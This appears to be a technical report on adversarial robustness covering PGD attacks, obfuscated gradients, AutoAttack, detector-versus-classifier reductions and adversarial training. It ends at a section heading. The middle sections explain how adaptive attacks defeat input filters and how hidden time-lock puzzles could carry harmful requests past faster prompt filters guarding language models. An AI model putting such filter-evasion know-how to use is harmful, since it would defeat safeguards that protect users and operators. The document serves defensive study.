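# Adversarial training, data augmentation, randomized smoothing and calibrated abstention: how they harden a model and what they cost in clean accuracy

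## Bounded perturbations, and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Typically, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes.

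Four methods try to build that ability into the model itself. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs altered to fool it. Data augmentation enlarges the training set with altered or generated inputs. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the class the model predicts most often across them. Calibrated abstention lets the model output "reject" when its confidence is too low to act on. Each method makes the model perform worse on ordinary inputs, and judging whether the added robustness justifies that loss requires a reliable way to measure robustness. Researchers have repeatedly measured it incorrectly, so this report covers measurement first.

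Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in image classifiers and named adversarial examples. They found the alterations with a slow optimization procedure, and the same altered image often fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for why such small changes fool networks and introduced a single-step attack.

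### Norms and budgets

To compare defences, researchers first fix a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and by how much. If x is the original input, as a list of numbers, and δ is the change, the attacker may submit x + δ for any δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The choice of norm determines how the size of δ is measured.

The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single number in the list. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8 levels at once. The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under l2, a large change to one pixel leaves less budget for changing the others.

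Most published measurements use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet is larger, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, and the usual l-infinity budget for ImageNet is 4/255. Robustness figures under different norms are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of l2 length 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. An l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by only about 2.3/255.

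These budgets rest on the assumption that a change that small never alters what the picture shows. This mostly holds, but in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small test with human viewers on the CIFAR-10 images that fooled their most robust model, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. If that estimate is right, even people can't achieve a perfect score at 8/255. A perfect score within the budget also wouldn't imply safety outside it, since a real attacker may rotate an image, recolour it or make a bigger change.

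### Why many tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one class if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. Suppose there are 100 weights of 0.1 each, and the total for some input, called its margin, is 0.8. An l-infinity attacker who lowers every input number by ε reduces the margin by 100 × 0.1 × ε, or 10 × ε. A budget of ε = 0.05 leaves a margin of 0.3, so the predicted class stays the same. A budget of 0.1 leaves a margin of −0.2, so the predicted class changes, even though no input number has moved by more than 0.1.

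In general, the attacker can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, by raising the inputs with negative weights and lowering the others. Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote this as εmn, for n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. The damage grows with the number of inputs while the l-infinity size of the change stays at ε, and images have thousands of inputs. When Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

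Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Suppose the 100 changes of 0.1 have random signs. Most of them cancel, so the effect on the margin has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise would have to be eight standard deviations from the mean to flip an answer that the attacker flips every time. Real networks show the same gap. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues measured 51% accuracy under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 0% under adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Training on random noise gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, and their one-step attack still produced error rates of 86% to 90%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

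This is why a third kind of change, common corruptions such as blur, needs its own test. Blur can be obvious and far larger than any adversarial budget, but nobody chose it to defeat the model. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on corrupted images as an average over corruption types and severities. They measure robustness to an attacker by the worst case, counting an image as a failure if even one change within the budget fools the model.

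### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the answer.

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy bracket the share of inputs on which the model withstands every allowed change, which usually can't be computed exactly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound, because it may have missed a change that works. A certificate gives a lower bound, often a very loose one, because the proof may fail on an input that is in fact safe. Occasionally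 the two bounds are close. For one digit classifier trained for certification, a proof covered 93.32% of test images at a budget of 0.3, and accuracy was 93.96% under the best attack by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The classifier's original paper had reported 96.38%, which was too high. On harder datasets the gap between the bounds is generally wide, so most of the literature relies on attacks, and the reliability of its robustness figures depends on the quality of those attacks.

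### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with full knowledge of the model (the white-box setting) can compute the gradient of its loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient shows whether to raise or lower each pixel to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack from 2014, moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. For a linear model, this is the worst possible perturbation within the ε limit. For a neural network it is an approximation, because the loss surface bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more bending in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This is evidence against linearity as a full explanation of adversarial examples in deep networks, although small changes to many pixels can still add up to a large effect.

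The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard attack. With L for the loss, y for the correct label and α for the step size, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where Π returns the result to the allowed set. For an l-infinity budget the attack runs as follows.

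1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Keep only its signs, and move each pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, pull it back to exactly ε away. Then clip it to the valid range, so that the result is still an image.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

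With a budget of 8, a pixel whose original value is 100 can go no higher than 108. If the step size is 2, the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which step 4 pulls back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Careful evaluations run the procedure several times from different random starts and count an image as robust only if every run fails. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), for example, uses 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with three restarts.

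Mądry's group also trained a CIFAR-10 model on PGD examples, and its measured robustness depended on the attack used. The model classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the model's robustness by about ten points.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD came close to the true worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. This has held up fairly well for their own model, but it failed badly for many other defences because their gradients were not useful for finding adversarial examples.

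### Hidden gradients

A defence can stop PGD without making the model more robust, by making the gradient useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on this effect. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the defenders had set.

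Defences hid their gradients in several ways, and the attackers found a way around each. Some defences processed the input with a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. The attackers ran that step normally when computing the prediction and replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences randomized the input or the network, so that a gradient from one random draw misled the attack. The attackers averaged the gradient over many draws to get a useful one. A few defences ran a long optimization loop before classifying, which made gradients vanish or explode. The attackers bypassed the loop by rewriting the problem in different variables. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), four of the broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when used without adversarial training. Mądry's adversarially trained model,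 one of the two that did not hide gradients, kept 47%.

These were adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence they face. Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of hidden gradients that an evaluator can look for:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs or works through a substitute model, beats a white-box attack;
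- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient steps miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero.

Researchers still run these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) plots accuracy falling as the budget and the number of steps rise. But passing the checks proves little on its own. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the symptoms do not cover every case and so cannot serve as a conclusive test. The problem persists. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one defence that cleans images by compressing them lost its apparent robustness once the attack accounted for the compression.

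### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and defenders have an incentive not to attack their own work too hard. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. They traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. When a model assigns nearly all its probability to one class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so the attack has no gradient to use. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant doesn't change its answers, but it can restore the gradient and lower the measured robustness.

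AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that stays the same when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

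The variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any single one. A CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the one unaffected by rescaling. Another, by Xiao and colleagues, stayed at its clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack. This is the symptom described in 2018, in which a black-box attack beats a white-box one. Across 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. The public release of Mądry's model fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

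AutoAttack became the usual way to measure robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that independently re-evaluates submitted models, is based on it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard across four combinations of dataset and budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had about 75% robust accuracy under an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

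A fixed test can overestimate a model's robustness because some defences happen to defeat its attacks. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites evidence that AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some defences that combine several models. RobustBench's maintainers respond by inviting adaptive attacks, listing the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model, and restricting entry. They exclude models that have zero gradients, run an optimization loop when predicting, or have any randomness in their predictions. The last rule excludes randomized smoothing as practitioners normally run it, so the case for that method rests on certificates instead. The leaderboard also requires a class label for every image, so it cannot include models that sometimes answer "reject".

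## Why filtering inputs does not replace a robust model

An input filter is a separate component that cleans, flags or blocks inputs before they reach the model. The model itself doesn't change, so if filters worked well enough, developers wouldn't have to give up clean accuracy to get robustness.

### Kinds of input filter

Preprocessing filters try to remove the attacker's perturbation by blurring, compressing or denoising an image, or by rounding its pixel values to a few levels. Detectors leave the image unchanged and try to recognise tampering. Most compute an anomaly score from either the classifier's confidence or its internal activations, and reject any input whose score crosses a threshold. Prompt classifiers are smaller models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that screen requests to a language model and block those that seem likely to produce a harmful answer. They look for harmful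 requests, not small perturbations, and text has no agreed equivalent of the l-infinity budget, so findings about image detectors don't carry over to them directly.

Filters have real advantages, and a recent detector illustrates several. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) left an image classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept its clean accuracy of about 93%, the system rejected 5.6% of unmodified images, and processing took about a third of a millisecond per image. An operator can retrain such a verifier, or move its threshold, without changing the classifier.

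Sometimes a filter is the only option, because many language models are proprietary and an outside body can't retrain them or inspect their weights. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to study filters. Filters do well against published attacks, which often leave recognisable traces, and against crude attacks whose makers didn't anticipate a filter.

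### When the attacker knows about the filter

An attacker can treat a filter and a model together as one larger model with an extra output, "rejected". This larger model has much the same weakness as the original, so the filter does not replace a robust model.

A learned filter is usually a neural network, and small changes to an input can mislead it just as they mislead a classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far hardened their filter, a verifier network, by training it on PGD examples made to fool both the classifier and the verifier. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, attackers got 53.8% of their successful adversarial images past the hardened verifier, and 99.8% past a version without that training. The verifier started as a copy of the classifier, but by the end of training its clean accuracy was 85.7%, against 93.4% for the classifier on the same images. This loss does not affect the system's answers,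 because the verifier only decides whether to reject an input. However, the part of the system that resists attack is still an adversarially trained model, placed beside the classifier instead of replacing it.

A developer could use a fixed rule, such as rounding pixel values, instead of a learned filter. The rule has no weights to exploit, but the model behind it still does, and Athalye and colleagues easily bypassed rounding. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) lists denoising and compression among the simple approaches that researchers already knew were ineffective.

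Filtering is also difficult because an input within the budget looks ordinary to people. Standard attacks often push a network's activations into unusual patterns, which a detector can pick up even when the image seems unchanged. But these patterns come from the particular attack, and staying within the budget doesn't require them. An attacker can add the detector's anomaly score to the quantity being minimised and look for a perturbation that changes the label and also scores as normal.

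Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran this test on four standard detectors, two based on the classifier's outputs and two on its activations. They measured how often an attacked image received a higher anomaly score than a clean one, which would happen half the time if the scores were random. On CIFAR-10, it happened between 0.6% and 3% of the time with these detectors, so the attacked image nearly always looked more normal than the clean one. Across three datasets, the detectors accepted 97% to 100% of the images that had fooled the classifier.

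This kind of attack assumes that the attacker knows the filter and can optimise against filter and model together. An attacker may know neither, which makes the attack harder, but secrecy is weak protection because adversarial examples often transfer between models and black-box attacks need only a model's outputs. Even a known filter should remove some attacks, since satisfying two networks at once is harder than satisfying one. Results for the hardened verifier support this. Under l-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, it accepted 51% to 57% of the images that fooled the classifier, depending on the dataset, and two attack procedures not used in its training did no better than the one that was.

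The protection didn't extend reliably to a different norm. Under an l2 attack with a budget of 3.0, the verifier accepted about 96% of the successful images on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN (photographed house numbers), but only 38% on STL-10 (larger object photographs). So a filter can add some protection against an informed attacker if its developers harden it for the right threat model. Tramèr used a proof to partly answer the more general question of whether a much better detector could remove the need for a robust classifier.

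### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier with one additional output, "reject". Let x be an unmodified input with correct label y. The detector is robust on x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- it labels x itself correctly, without rejecting it;
- for every input within distance ε of x, it either answers y or rejects.

The requirement on x rules out a detector that achieves perfect safety by rejecting everything. Distance can be any metric, including l-infinity and l2.

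Suppose a detector f rejects or mislabels a share α of unmodified inputs and is not robust at distance ε on a share β. By the theorem, anyone who has f can use it to build a classifier g that never rejects and whose error rate is at most α on unmodified inputs and at most β under any attack within ε/2.

The classifier g handles an input z, which may or may not be an attacked one, as follows.

1. Run f on z. If f gives a label, return that label.
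2. If f rejects z, search everything within distance ε/2 of z for an input w that f does not reject, and return f's label for w.
3. If f rejects everything in that region, return a label at random.

On unmodified inputs, g returns the correct label whenever f does, so g makes no more errors than f.

Suppose g mislabels an attacked input z within ε/2 of x. The proof shows that f then can't have been robust on x at distance ε. There are only three ways g could have mislabeled z.

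- **The detector gave z a wrong label.** Since z is within ε/2 of x, it is also within ε, and f neither rejected it nor answered y. So f is not robust on x.
- **The detector rejected z, and g took a wrong label from w.** By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to w, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So f gave a wrong label to an input within ε of x, and is not robust on x.
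- **The detector rejected everything within ε/2 of z, and g guessed.** The original input x is itself within ε/2 of z. So f rejected an unmodified input, which counts as a failure, and is again not robust on x.

Therefore, if an attack within ε/2 defeats g on an input, f fails on that input at distance ε. The share of such inputs is at most β, which completes the proof.

Suppose the original input is at 0 on a number line, ε is 8, and the attacker moves the input to 4. If f rejects it there, g searches from 0 to 8 for a point that f accepts. The search is certain to succeed because f accepts the original input at 0, and the label g finds is right because a robust f never gives a wrong label in that range.

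Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many, because its valid messages are far enough apart that a message with that many errors is still closest to the one sent. For example, if a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since two flips never turn one valid message into the other, and can correct one flipped bit by choosing the nearer valid message. In Tramèr's construction, the original image corresponds to the valid message, the attacker's perturbation to the errors, and g's search to the decoding step.

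Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of the attacked input, including the midpoint between that input and x. The midpoint is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier wasn't robust at x. However, the detector also rejects unmodified inputs wherever the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

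Together, the two results mean that a model allowed to reject inputs can be robust at twice the distance of one that must classify every input, if running time doesn't matter. Certified methods fit this pattern closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255 and a separately developed detector with 37% at 8/255. For a classifier at 8/255 and a detector at 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

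### Fourteen published detectors

The theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. For example, claiming 90% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at 8/255 would be equivalent, apart from running time, to claiming 90% for a classifier at 4/255. In 2022, researchers would have doubted the classifier claim immediately, because the best robust accuracy at 4/255 was about 79% without extra training data. They might not have doubted the detector claim, because they generally thought detection was easier and had no long-standing baseline for it.

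Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many papers reported false alarms and missed attacks separately, so he added those two rates to the classifier's ordinary error rate and subtracted the total from 100%. This counts some images twice, so it tends to understate the robustness a paper claimed. He then compared each result with the most robust classifier known at half the distance. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than that.

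Some of the gaps were large. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 detector against l2 attacks of size 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Raghuram and colleagues had tested their detector with adaptive attacks, but their figures still implied 56% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 distance of 4, against 10% for the best classifier at 2. On handwritten digits they used a distance of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much room can replace a 3 with a real 8, and no detector can be expected to notice. The gap was much smaller for a few of the twelve detectors, including one ImageNet detector with 7% against the best classifier's 5%.

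None of the 14 detector papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. It is more likely that their results looked strong because most of them had tested only fixed attacks, which took no account of the detector. Tramèr treated the results as estimates of worst-case performance. Some of the experiments could not support that reading, but a reader would need a worst-case estimate before relying on a detector. Stronger attacks later broke several of the 14 detectors.

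The comparison needs updating as classifiers improve. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench now has about 75% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a detector with 75% at 16/255 would no longer imply a classifier more robust than existing ones. The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far passes the check easily. It stopped about 43% of successful attacks at 8/255 on a classifier with 93% clean accuracy, which gives roughly 40% robust accuracy with rejection. That implies a classifier with about 40% robust accuracy at 4/255, which would have been unremarkable even in 2022.

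### What the reduction leaves open

The classifier g is a theoretical construction that cannot be run in practice. On a CIFAR-10 image with a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take nine whole-number levels, which gives about 10^2931 images to check. An ordinary optimiser could search for an accepted image, but it would not be guaranteed to find one.

The reduction therefore doesn't show that robust detectors are impossible, or even that a fast robust detector is as hard to build as a fast robust classifier. There could be problems where a fast robust detector exists but every robust classifier is too slow to use. Researchers have constructed artificial datasets on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, under cryptographic assumptions. Tramèr notes that his theorem doesn't rule out robust detectors for these datasets, because the slow classifier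 it yields wouldn't contradict the hardness results.

Tramèr still takes the theorem seriously because robust classifiers don't seem to be limited by computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and still do far worse on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. The construction of g uses no additional data, only more computation at prediction time, and Tramèr knew of no way to turn such computation into robustness. This judgment concerns the methods of 2022, and a new method could overturn it. Until then, an extraordinary result for a detector deserves as much suspicion as the matching result for a classifier.

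The theorem also requires a true distance metric. An attacker who places a patch on part of an image is usually limited by the patch's size, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the second case of the proof fails for these attacks.

### Prompt filters weaker than the model

For language models, running time is the heart of the matter. Ball and colleagues proved a theorem about prompt filters that are much faster than the model they guard. Their starting point is any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, such as the questions of honest users. The theorem states that there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts such that:

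- the adversarial prompts lead the model to produce harmful outputs;
- no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic device that hides a message so that the sender can make the puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long computation to open it, even with many processors running in parallel. In the proof, the puzzle conceals a harmful request. The model has time to solve it, but the faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The attacker and the model share no secret. The constructed model almost always behaves exactly like an ordinary one on innocent prompts, so testing it on them would reveal little.

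The main objection is that nobody would build this model. It looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts, solves them and carries out what it finds, and Ball and colleagues concede that such behaviour may be contrived. They reply that an outside body imposing a filter without access to a model's internals needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. They add that vulnerabilities that once looked artificial have later caused real damage, such as the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. Their reply rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not show how well a filter can protect a particular model that contains no such mechanism.

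The theorem also requires a large gap in running time between the filter and the model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) observes that guard models are in practice much smaller than the models they protect, because a large guard would add delay and cost. The newest Llama Guard it mentions has about 12 billion parameters. But the formal theorem, in the paper's 2025 version, covers filters whose running time is below t to the power of some ε between 0 and 1, where t is roughly the model's own running time (this ε is not the perturbation budget). If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply to filters that take far fewer than a million. The gap is much narrower for a guard that is ten or a hundred times smaller than its model, so the theorem is better evidence that low-compute filtering has a limit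 in principle than that any existing guard has reached it.

Like most cryptographic assumptions, this one is unproved, and recent events give reason to ask how firm it is. The original time-lock puzzle relies on repeated squaring modulo the product of two large primes, as in RSA encryption, and anyone who can find the primes can open the puzzle quickly. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported that both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and said that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from a related government warning that the weak point was probably a family of 256-bit elliptic curves and that RSA might hold up for now.

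The theorem could still hold if RSA were broken. In 2025, Ball and colleagues proved it only for the RSA-based time-lock puzzle and left other puzzles to future work. The 2026 version assumes time-lock puzzles in general, together with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. By 2025, other researchers had built time-lock puzzles on a version of learning with errors, a problem from the same branch of mathematics as the main post-quantum standards.

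Checking the model's answers instead of its prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. That result concerns harm that neither the filter nor the model can recognise directly, such as the long-run consequences of a complicated business plan. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise in the answer.

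### Combining filters with robust models

If a filter stops 90% of attacks and the model alone withstands half of all attacks, the two together will limit successful attacks to 5% only if those that pass the filter are no more dangerous to the model than the rest. An adaptive attacker searches for inputs that defeat both, so robust accuracy should be measured on the whole system, under an attack aimed at the whole system.

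The combined loss of clean accuracy is easier to predict. Suppose a robust model has 90% clean accuracy and the filter in front of it rejects 5% of ordinary inputs. The system then answers between 85% and 90% of ordinary inputs correctly, depending on how many of the rejected inputs the model would have got wrong.

Operators can update a filter to block a newly discovered attack within days, without retraining the model. A filter can also block inputs that fall outside any perturbation budget, such as a corrupted file or a plainly harmful request. A hardened filter makes it harder for an informed attacker to succeed, as the verifier did. Some filters work best as part of a model-level defence, like the denoisers that clean noisy copies of an image before a smoothed classifier takes its vote.

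The model-level defence matters most for the inputs that the filter lets through. It doesn't depend on attackers not knowing about the filter, and it still limits the damage when one gets past it. In a language model, refusal training adds a check inside the model, where it has the model's full computing time and can use whatever the model has computed from the prompt. The theorem about faster filters doesn't apply to such a check, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a good one either.

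## Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. At every step, the training program alters a batch of images to fool the model as it currently stands, and the model learns from the altered images with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack in 2014. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead and stated the goal as an optimization problem:

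min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss. The attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, which is the inner maximum, and the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low, which is the outer minimum. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no allowed change fools the model on that image. Training only approximates the maximum with PGD, so it doesn't prove that the model is robust.

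With settings now common for CIFAR-10, one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Add a random change of up to 8/255 to every colour value.
3. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 each, with the weights held fixed, to raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient, and discard the attacked images.

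Mądry's group used seven attack steps instead of ten. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack within a batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it appears in training.

Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Under those conditions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for real networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

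Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. Some small networks that learned well from clean digits predicted a single class for every image when Mądry's group trained them against PGD. A robust classifier must keep its decision boundary outside the whole box of allowed changes around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone does.

### Why it flattens the loss

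For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Let m be the margin on the correct side, so that a positive m means a correct answer, and let ‖w‖₁ be the sum of the absolute weights. The worst l-infinity change lowers m by ε‖w‖₁. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), adversarial training therefore minimises

log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

This resembles weight decay, which adds a multiple of the weights' size to the loss. But weight decay adds the same amount however well the model classifies an example, whereas here the penalty is inside the loss, so its effect depends on the margin. In the earlier example with 100 weights of 0.1, a budget of 0.05 lowered the margin from 0.8 to 0.3, which raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.55. For an input with a margin of 8, the same reduction of 0.5 raises the loss by only about 0.0002. For an input misclassified by a wide margin, it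 raises the loss by nearly the full 0.5. So the pressure to shrink the weights comes mostly from examples that are misclassified or close to the boundary, and it fades as the margins grow.

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels plays a role similar to that of the weights in a linear model. Changing each pixel by up to a small ε can raise the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training on worst-case inputs reduces that sum near each training image. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes this as flattening the loss with respect to the input. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, training with it also penalises a loss that is flat at the original image but rises steeply a little further away.

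### TRADES

Mądry's objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up for a given budget. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one with a method called TRADES. They start from the observation that a model can fail on an input under attack in two ways. Either it already misclassifies the unmodified input, or it classifies that input correctly but the decision boundary lies within ε of it. Since the two cases can't overlap,

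robust error = natural error + boundary error

Mądry's CIFAR-10 model is 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under PGD. Its natural error is 12.7% and its boundary error is 41.5%, so most of its failures under attack are on images it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.

Lowering either natural or robust error can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example where inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because perturbing the input can't change its answer. The example is artificial because an attacker can move any input into a region where the other class is correct.

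Error rates are counts and have no useful gradient, so TRADES minimises a smooth substitute:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ), with x′ within ε of x

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images. The coefficient β weights the second term. For two-class problems, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this kind gives an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. The multi-class version is a heuristic based on that result.

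During training, PGD now searches for the image whose predictions differ most from those on the clean image, regardless of the label. This divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so the attack first adds a tiny amount of random noise.

Raising β makes the model more robust and less accurate on clean images. Zhang and colleagues measured this for a small network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and 20 steps of PGD.

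| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The tradeoff gets steadily worse as β increases. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 11 points of robust accuracy and loses less than 2 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 gains 1 point and loses 2. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

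With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry's public model had 47.04% robust accuracy under a similar attack, almost ten points lower. Much of that difference depended on when training stopped.

### Robust overfitting

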